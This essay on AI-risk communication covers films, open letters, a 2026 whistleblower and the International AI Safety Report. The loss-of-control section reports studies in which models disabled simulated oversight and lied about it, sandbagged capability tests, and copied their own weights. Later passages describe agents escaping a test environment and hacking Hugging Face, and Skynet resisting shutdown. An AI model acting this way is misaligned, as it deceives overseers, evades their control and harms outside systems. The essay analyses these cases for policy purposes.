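The essay *Is this a game, or is it real?* quotes the scholar Stephanie Schulte, who found that every major American news organization asked officials whether the plot of *WarGames* could come true. What ordinary viewers believed afterwards is much less clear, so the case for the film's influence depends on its effect on a handful of officials.

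### Mission: Impossible and Slaughterbots

In 2023 Joe Biden watched Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine, during a weekend at Camp David. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported the remark on 30 October, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI. Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order, which is more than Reed had claimed.

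Boak and O'Brien describe many other influences. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Such fakes led him to prioritize labelling AI-generated content. The order's requirement that leading developers share safety test results is closer to the film's plot, but the order as a whole built on promises that companies had already made. Reed's remark is decent evidence that the film added to Biden's worries, but it doesn't link the film to any particular clause of the order.

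Specialists had more control over Slaughterbots, a campaign film from November 2017. Stuart Russell, who had the idea, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he and his colleagues were failing to explain the risks of autonomous weapons to the public or to officials (Crowder, 2017). In the film, which lasts under eight minutes, a chief executive shows an audience a tiny drone that recognizes a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Terrorists soon use swarms of them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, paid for the film. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) announced its launch in Geneva, where governments were discussing such weapons.

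The film had hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube within weeks, though that figure measures only attention. The campaigners wanted a global ban, but according to Common Dreams (2017) the talks ended with a call for further talks. Russell considered this a small victory, since one unwilling country could have stopped the process, but he did not credit the film with it. He thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not.

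The film also annoyed some people who knew the subject. Paul Scharre, a researcher at the American think tank CNAS, called Slaughterbots science fiction and complained that its slick production helped to hide "leaps of logic" (extract in CNAS, 2017). Mind Matters (2018) reproduces his list of the plot's four assumptions: governments mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, they fail to keep them from terrorists, the terrorists are capable of large coordinated attacks, and no defence works. Russell disagreed about defences, saying that he knew of no effective ones. A written threat model would have set out these assumptions one by one, whereas someone watching the film takes them in together and may not notice each one.

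### An invented march and a real law

None of these films was tested with a proper control group. In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) ran a fairer test of a much smaller piece of fiction, a five-minute cartoon they had written and produced for about $11,000. They recruited about 6,000 Americans online who believed that people cause climate change but did not know that their government had recently made much progress on it. Everyone watched a video about emissions targets. For a random two-thirds, the video also explained the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in US history. Half of that group then watched the cartoon.

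In the cartoon, a young woman called Annie loses her dog, Gilbert, in a heatwave. An elderly man persuades her that citizens can force governments to act, and she helps him recruit people for a climate march. Thousands come, television stations broadcast her interview, and a climate bill passes.

| Outcome | Facts about the law | Added effect of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that government responds to citizens | +0.07 standard deviations | +0.5 standard deviations |
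| Donations to climate lobbying groups | No effect | +19% |
| Looking up nearby climate marches | No effect | +54% |
| Emailing Congress | No effect | No detectable effect |

If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.5 standard deviations moves an average person above about 69% of those who did not see the story, while a rise of 0.07 moves them above only 53%. The donations involved real money, since participants chose how much of an $80 prize to give away if they won it. The story's effects were still strong in a second survey one to four days later, which was run under another researcher's name so that participants would not connect the two surveys.

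This is good evidence that a short story can do more than a set of facts, at least for a few days and among people who already agree with its message. Only 9% of the sample were Republicans. Looking up a march takes much less effort than attending one, and the story did not get more people to email Congress. Unlike The Day After, it gave viewers something to do and showed it succeeding, which may be why their sense of political influence rose when that of the 1983 respondents had fallen. The comparison is loose, since the two studies are more than thirty years apart and concern different dangers.

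The result is also slightly uncomfortable, because Annie's fictional march did far more than the real law to persuade people that the actual government listens to its citizens. That does no harm if they are right, but a story with a false account of politics, or of how AI works, might be just as persuasive.

### Does AI fiction mislead?

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI in summer 2020, from fields including computing, literature and ethics. The interviewees complained that popular stories go to extremes, in which AI either solves the world's problems, sometimes as if by magic, or takes over the world or threatens people's jobs and safety. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies, and wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as housework, health care and conservation. One spoke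 of a "story crisis". Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories distract and mislead the public, although they accept that stories about superintelligence and existential risk are important.

The interviews show what these specialists think, but not what films do to audiences, because nobody interviewed the audiences. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about stories rather than the stories themselves. They also asked which stories were dominant and which were missing, so the interviewees had little reason to dispute that some were.

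Grba (2025) goes further in *Insidious Imaginaries*, arguing that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because its authors write drama for a popular market. Critics of AI 2027 make a similar charge. Grba also thinks the damage extends to scientists and engineers, who grew up on these stories and may favour the ideas in them over better ones. This is a reasonable warning, but where an idea comes from cannot settle whether it is true.

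Defenders of fiction can reply that most people will never read a technical argument about AI, but a familiar story at least gives them a first picture of the danger, which experts can then correct. Reagan's question about WarGames is the best example. The Terminator films are a harder test of this argument because they are many people's first picture of dangerous AI. In them, a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off.

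Russell once attended a meeting about autonomous weapons with a very senior US Defense Department official. The official told the visitors in all seriousness that he had consulted his experts and that there was no risk of such weapons taking over the world like Skynet in the Terminator films. Russell was actually worried that one person could launch millions of them. The official's idea of the danger came from film, so he had asked his experts about the wrong one.

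The comparison works better for loss of control. Skynet fights its operators to avoid being shut down, much as the abstract argument predicts a capable system would. But the argument does not require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. Grba objects to Bostrom that a program built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. This is a good objection to Skynet, but it does not address Bostrom's main argument that power is useful for whatever goal the program already has. People who know the danger only from the films could easily dismiss it on the same grounds, and according to Krueger, many AI researchers did dismiss it as science fiction.

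Films prompted both Reagan and the defence official to question experts, but only Reagan learned something useful. WarGames showed a real weakness, which the screenwriters had checked with the man who knew most about it. However, two anecdotes are weak evidence that expert help explains the difference, and Scharre found Slaughterbots misleading even though it began as a one-page outline by Russell.

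## Short statements by senior scientists, from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, prominent AI scientists have tried to make people worry about AI by signing warnings that contain no story and little argument. Readers who take these warnings seriously do so mainly because of who signed them.

### A six-month pause and a single sentence

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also proposed government policies such as new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability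 for harm. It cited immediate harms, such as propaganda and lost jobs, as well as existential risk, including "loss of control of our civilization".

The letter has 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio signed it, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. The letter specified a threshold and a length of time for the pause, so anybody could see that its demand had failed when no leading company paused.

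On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, released the 22-word extinction statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists also signed.

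The organizers kept the statement short on purpose. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might overcome this. Price's reputation trap suggests that a scientist who raises the subject alone may look eccentric, but one who signs with hundreds of others, including Turing Award winners, has much less to fear.

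A short statement also gives people fewer reasons to refuse to sign. Suppose a letter makes five claims, and 80% of the experts who might sign accept each one. If their doubts about the claims are unrelated, only about a third will accept all five. Someone who feared extinction but thought a six-month pause would achieve nothing could not honestly sign the pause letter. Altman and Hassabis could sign the May sentence without changing their companies' work, but signing the pause letter would have meant promising to halt the most important part of it.

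The drawback was that nobody could tell what the signatories agreed about. Journalists complained that the statement was vague about how an AI catastrophe would happen, as in The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?* Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told a journalist by email that malicious people might use AI to design bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, or might deliberately release an AI system that tries to harm humanity. Both scenarios begin with human malice, but a signatory whose main fear was that a well-meaning company would lose control of its own system had signed the same sentence.

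### From the statement to speeches and summits

A politician can repeat a sentence this short. Bareis and colleagues point out that when Commission president von der Leyen echoed the statement in the European Parliament in September 2023, she used its phrase "risk of extinction from AI". It is less clear whether the statement changed European policy, since the Commission had already proposed its AI Act in April 2021.

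Bareis and colleagues believe that such talk is already shaping policy, and they disapprove. Besides the speech, they cite SB 1047, a failed California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill is better evidence of influence than the phrase borrowed in the speech, but that influence came from drafting, which the Center could have done without collecting signatures.

The statement's connection with the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is inferred from timing. The government announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement was published. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. However, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the week before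 the statement, ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas, and governments don't usually conceive and announce a summit within eight days. The statement may have made it easier to justify a meeting about extreme risks, and that meeting led to the International AI Safety Report, a far longer and more cautious document.

### The case that talk of extinction is a distraction

Critics thought the publicity was doing damage. In the June 2023 editorial that Price attacks, Nature's editors argued that if AI seems all-powerful, countries will compete to have it, which brings technology companies more investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that company executives and technologists, a rather uniform group, end up dominating the discussion. Both arguments appear in an extract on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Amba Kak, the institute's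 director, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American that year. As Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, summarize it, stories about what AI might do in future draw attention away from harm that researchers have already demonstrated, and this suits technology companies. (The pause letter cites an earlier paper by Bender in support of its claims about risk, which suggests that its drafters had hoped to appeal to both camps.)

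Four AI researchers at Google and Canadian universities made the argument in more detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply to the extinction statement. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their two colleagues accept that a rogue superintelligence could conceivably kill everyone, but they object to the words "global priority". They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so making the prevention of extinction a priority must push something else down the list. Laws written for one danger may also make another worse. A ban on releasing AI models openly might stop an uncontrolled system from spreading, but it would make AI less transparent and could protect monopolies. The researchers compare the danger to an asteroid strike, a known threat to humanity that receives little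 funding because it is so unlikely.

The asteroid comparison only works if extinction from AI is also very unlikely. Richards and colleagues think it is, because AI depends on people for its chips and electricity, and they expect plenty of warning before that changes. Someone who accepts the median estimate of 5% from surveys of AI researchers will find the comparison unconvincing. The argument about limited time and money doesn't depend on the comparison. It assumes that the two kinds of risk compete for a fixed amount of attention, but Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue AI has drawn policymakers and the public to AI safety in general.

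### Testing the distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their predictions in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

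Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risk, another only about immediate harms and a third only about the benefits of AI, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Across the three studies, participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be.

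The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. A P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted the P-values upwards because they were testing many hypotheses at once. By convention, a result counts as significant if its P-value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Change | Adjusted P-value |
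|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
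| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem somewhat more plausible, but when the third study repeated the question on a ten-point scale, the rise of 0.31 was not significant after adjustment. The wording was also unclear, because participants rated how likely AI was to cause something "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

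For immediate harms, most of the changes were increases, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the second study. Its P-value of 0.051 only just misses the threshold for significance, and the fall is nearly 5% of the length of the scale, compared with 7% for the first study's rise in perceived existential harm. But the third study, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one of each kind, showed no fall. Chance is the most likely explanation for the second study's result, though a fourth study would be useful.

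Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles will make the public forget about bias and job losses.

Participants in the experiments read five headlines and answered questions in one sitting, so the results can't show what happens after years of such coverage. The experiments also barely test the argument of Richards and colleagues. A survey respondent can give high ratings to both extinction and fraud, but a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill has to choose between them. To test the argument, researchers would have to follow budgets and legislation, and compare places where extinction dominated the debate with places where it did not.

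### Telling people that experts are worried

The headlines in Zurich described dangers, whereas a signed statement mostly tells people that experts are worried. A small poll suggests that knowing experts are worried may persuade hardly anyone. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, showed each person one of eleven short written arguments, and then asked again. One argument was a dummy, presented as being about a threat to humanity but containing only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

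In the main round of about 500 people, 65% gave the same answer afterwards, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, below the dummy argument. Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, such as people using catastrophic tools, did best, ahead of arguments about hostile new agents.

Participants may have been deferring to experts, although the result could also suggest that the public doesn't care what experts think. Before reading anything, participants put the chance of disaster at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. The argument from expert opinion gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and a reader of the post pointed out that people may simply have moved towards that figure. For example, someone who lowers their estimate from 24% to 15% after learning that specialists say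 5% is deferring to experts.

The poll also divided 500 people among eleven arguments, which left only about 45 for each, and AI Impacts calls it "small and scrappy". Participants' answers were sometimes hard to understand. One rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Participants rated the dummy argument third most compelling. In an earlier round, which presented each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. This is a concern for anyone who relies on a short statement, because somebody nearly always supplies the counterargument in public debate.

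### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a very short text that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". The institute counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times the pause letter's total. Open letters collect signatures from whoever hears about them, so this total shows a successful campaign more than a change in expert opinion.

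The text has no time limit that could expire and embarrass the signatories. But the threshold is harder to check than "more powerful than GPT-4", and it is unclear who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. AI researchers disagree so much about the risk that they may never reach one. People who want a delay of a few years and people who want a permanent ban can therefore both sign.

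In July 2026, nearly 1,400 staff at AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to regulate the industry and slow the pace of AI, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. The letter got far less attention than one employee who acted alone two months later.

### How "could" became a deadline

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces his most quoted sentence, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Read literally, this means only that AI developers believe such an outcome is possible, and it includes no probability or mechanism.

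Gold and colleagues describe Coxon as relatively junior and report that his post gained attention after a more senior colleague endorsed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He said he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to NDTV, he added that the risk from present models was low.

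The post had over 150 million views within two days. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) attributes this partly to events that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers therefore had a recent example of AI getting out of control. Coxon could also answer the usual suspicion about motives. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

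Hubinger and Coxon had referred to different periods, and only Hubinger had given a probability, but several journalists confused or misreported their statements. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, producing a forecast that neither had made. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) gave Coxon a date derived from Hubinger's decade and a safety job he had not held. Gold and colleagues reported Hubinger's "above 10%" as under 10%. Forlini's headline presented a belief common among developers as Coxon's own claim, with a year, although the version that Fortune prepared for sharing online, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, has no date. The Associated Press report, *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026), erred towards caution by changing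 "the people building AI" to some of them and killing everyone to threatening human life.

Most of these headlines kept the word "could", but a year in a headline is easier to remember than a qualifier. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) objects to this in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, an essay for editors. He argues that a date for extinction combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence: dangerous capabilities must arrive by then, somebody must deploy them, the safeguards must fail, and the result must kill everyone. He wants journalists to keep qualifying words in headlines and to say early on whether an alarming claim comes from an experiment, a forecast or a hypothetical scenario.

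People who read Hubinger's number correctly could still interpret it very differently. Inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Most people would hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a 10% chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Their alarm is hard to call a misunderstanding, because it is a reasonable response if Hubinger meant the figure. He could have said that nobody knows without giving a number, if that was what he meant.

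Other critics complained that the warning was too vague to act on. Forlini notes that Coxon published no internal documents, named no project that should stop and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that general fear would lead to terrible policy. These complaints are mostly fair, although Coxon did write that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. His argument was also more specific than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate under competitive pressure, and that private firms should not make such decisions alone.

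When a warning doesn't explain how AI would cause harm, people have to imagine it. Coxon gave them a familiar picture in an interview for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), saying that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". Viewers who remembered how the senior defence official had dismissed Skynet might have found the comparison unhelpful.

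Forlini still thought Coxon had done some good, because other employees may find it easier to speak up if nobody expects them to bring proof. The Center for AI Safety had kept its statement to one sentence for much the same reason. But when a friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about the coming AI apocalypse, Forlini had no answer to pass on, since Coxon had addressed his main appeal to other AI researchers.

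## The International AI Safety Report and the choice not to recommend

On 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley summit, the countries attending agreed to support a report on the state of scientific knowledge about the most advanced AI systems. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of that year's public warnings, to chair it. The summit chair's announcement, the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), said the report would summarize existing research rather than produce new material, and would "not make policy or regulatory recommendations". This rule was already in place when Bengio took the job.

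The report was modelled on the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. A week before the summit, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) had proposed a similar International Panel on AI Safety, free from political interference. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a co-author. The UK government later said that the practices of bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the report's guiding principles.

### Who writes the report and who can object

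The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out principles that let Bengio appoint the writers and make the final decisions on scope and wording. Each participating country nominates one expert to a panel that comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. At the IPCC, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A single government therefore has much less power to weaken the AI report than to weaken an IPCC summary. This removes one suspected cause of scientific understatement, but it makes the report depend more on Bengio's judgement.

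More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then the national panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society organizations commented on a combined draft. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned about the risk for years, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Contributors do not have to endorse every line, but a report shaped by people with such different views was unlikely to read as advocacy.

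According to a web page about the first edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, neither industry nor governments influenced the content. However, the UK government owns the copyright and runs the secretariat, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers. The writers could reject any comment, but outsiders cannot see which ones they accepted and so have to take the report's independence partly on trust.

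### Two editions and the updates between them

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. Parts of it were out of date before it appeared. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI published early results from a new model, o3. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach until recently. He told people to read the risk assessments with this in mind.

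By October 2025 the team had decided that the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and it began issuing short updates. In the first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the best systems could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. The second update, published in November, covered safeguards (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

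The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and has a narrower scope than the first. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks that arise from the most capable systems, and leaves the wider concerns to other bodies such as a new United Nations panel. It still covers fraud, fake images and job losses. People who believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate harms could fairly object that choosing topics is also a judgement about priorities, even in a report that makes no recommendations.

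The other change was a cautious move towards forecasting. Bengio and colleagues included forecasts of AI's capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The scenario set ranges from stagnation to acceleration. It describes what AI might be able to do but doesn't describe a catastrophe.

### How the writers describe loss of control

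Loss of control is probably the most disputed subject in the report. The 2026 report defines it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this requires a system that is capable of undermining human control, tends to use that capability, and is deployed where it has the opportunity.

The International AI Safety Report gives evidence for each condition and then explains the limits of that evidence. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models did worse than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights (the numbers that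 make up a trained model) to a new server. But models still failed on long tasks, and they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities that loss of control would require.

The two editions describe expert disagreement about loss of control differently. In Bengio's 2025 edition, some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest probability that deserves attention because the outcome could be so severe. The 2026 edition describes only two groups, those who find it implausible and those who find it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention. The change may only be editorial, but a minister who read only the later section would not learn that some experts expect loss of control to happen. Neither section gives a probability or the number of experts in each group,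 although surveys such as that of Grace and colleagues offer rough figures for both.

Both editions mention extinction as a possible outcome without explaining how it would happen. The 2025 edition acknowledges that researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes", and the next edition lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence. Both descriptions of the literature were accurate, but the Bletchley mandate limited the report to summarizing published research, so it could not supply the missing threat models itself. Paul Christiano's reasons why worried researchers wrote so few concrete stories therefore also help explain why the report doesn't describe how extinction would happen.

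The section ends by noting that keeping AI out of critical systems may sacrifice benefits, while letting it in may increase the risk if safeguards fail. Elsewhere, the International AI Safety Report calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. It does not say which mistake would be worse. Huw Price uses a comparison with emergency doctors to argue that, for extinction, waiting is worse. The 2025 edition of the report came closer to this view when it warned that, if progress were extremely fast and models commonly hid their misalignment, waiting for clear evidence might not leave enough time to prepare.

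The report's reassuring parts were soon tested when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in summer 2026. In September the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, published a brief on the incident. In the UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

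This does not quite contradict what he had published in February. The panel considers control lost when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. That is a much lower bar than control being extremely costly or impossible to regain, and people did halt the agents. The panel also declined to predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Even so, an official who had read in February that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible" could reasonably have expected more than a few months' notice.

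### The honest broker and the advocate

The official documents often repeat the rule against recommendations but barely argue for it. The 2024 principles require the writers to be "neutral on policy issues". The stated purpose is to inform decisions in many countries and support evidence-based discussion. Readers have to piece together a fuller defence from general debates about scientific advice. That defence has three premises: scientists who recommend policies lose credibility, credibility is what gives scientists influence, and other people will draw the policy conclusions.

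The usual terms for the roles experts play in policy come from the political scientist Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007). An issue advocate tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices, ideally to one. An honest broker widens or clarifies the choices so that people with different values can choose for themselves. A science arbiter answers factual questions without weighing in on the options. Pielke is most critical of "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as though it followed from the science.

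By this scheme the International AI Safety Report is closer to arbitration than to honest brokerage. An honest broker would set out policy options, such as licences for advanced models, legal liability for developers and compulsory incident reports, and estimate what each would cost and prevent. Bengio and colleagues do some of this when they discuss how well particular safeguards work, but they could go further without recommending anything. The IPCC is also supposed to avoid prescribing policy, and it still compares the costs of different ways to cut emissions. The comparison would be harder for AI because there is so little experience with the policies.

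### Do recommendations and doubts cost trust?

The best-known test of the first premise comes from climate science. In *Does engagement in advocacy hurt the credibility of scientists?*, Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts, assigned at random. The posts ranged from a plain report of a finding, through a general call for action, to support for a particular policy. The scientist's credibility was about equally high after five of the six posts, and lower only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, an equally specific policy, did not lower it. None of the posts significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

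So the premise is too broad. Recommending a policy did not in itself damage the scientist's credibility, but recommending nuclear power did, and an AI expert cannot know in advance which proposal will get a similar reaction. The experiment also had only about 200 people in each group. A study of that size will usually detect a drop of 0.3 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one, and small losses could add up for someone who makes recommendations every week.

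The result is only weak evidence about AI. Climate change was already partisan in the United States, and many participants probably had a view of climate scientists before they saw any post. If opinions about AI are less settled, a recommendation might have a larger effect on how people see the expert, for better or worse. The participants were also members of the public judging one man's post, whereas the International AI Safety Report is a collective document for officials. A recommendation from a hundred experts might look more authoritative, or it might lead a government that disliked it to stop nominating anyone.

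Bengio and colleagues also admit ignorance throughout their report, which some scientists fear will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 participants in total. People read figures on topics such as unemployment and migration, either alone or with a statement of uncertainty. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words ("it could be somewhat higher or lower") rather than as a numerical range.

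This is encouraging for experts who want to be open about what they don't know. It also suggests that the loss-of-control section uses the less trusted format, since it describes the spread of opinion entirely in words. Giving a range of estimates from surveys might not have reduced readers' trust. But a government can reduce the uncertainty in an unemployment figure by using a larger sample, whereas experts disagree about whether extinction from AI is possible at all. Readers could react much worse to "some experts consider this implausible and others do not" than to a margin of error, and the experiments don't test that.

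### Trusted and ignored

The second premise is that credibility brings influence. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifty-two per cent thought that scientists should be more involved in making policy, and only 23% opposed scientists actively advocating particular policies. The rest were not all in favour of advocacy, since people could also choose the middle of the scale, but the figures give little support to the idea that the public wants scientists to stay out of politics.

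The survey asked about scientists in general. Many prominent AI experts work or have worked for the companies whose products they discuss, and people may trust them less than they trust glaciologists. People may also say they want scientists involved in policy while imagining policies they already like. Most importantly, a government can respect experts without doing what they suggest. Willis Ware, for example, had been a credible authority on computer security for sixteen years before the film WarGames prompted a president to ask about it.

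Credibility depends on more than neutrality. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the UN panel has yet to establish its independence and should publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does. Withholding recommendations does little to reassure a reader who suspects that the writer owns shares in an AI company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes seeking political legitimacy by letting an advisory council review the panel's annual report and add footnotes.

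One practical argument for neutrality is that it keeps rival governments involved. This seemed to work in 2025, when both China and the United States nominated experts. In 2026 China did so again, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not on the list. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on Bengio's website, lists 29 nations, one fewer than before (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The American government may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to the report's content. Still, the promise to make no recommendations was not enough to keep the United States on the panel, though it may have helped to keep the other 29 countries.

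### Who draws the conclusions?

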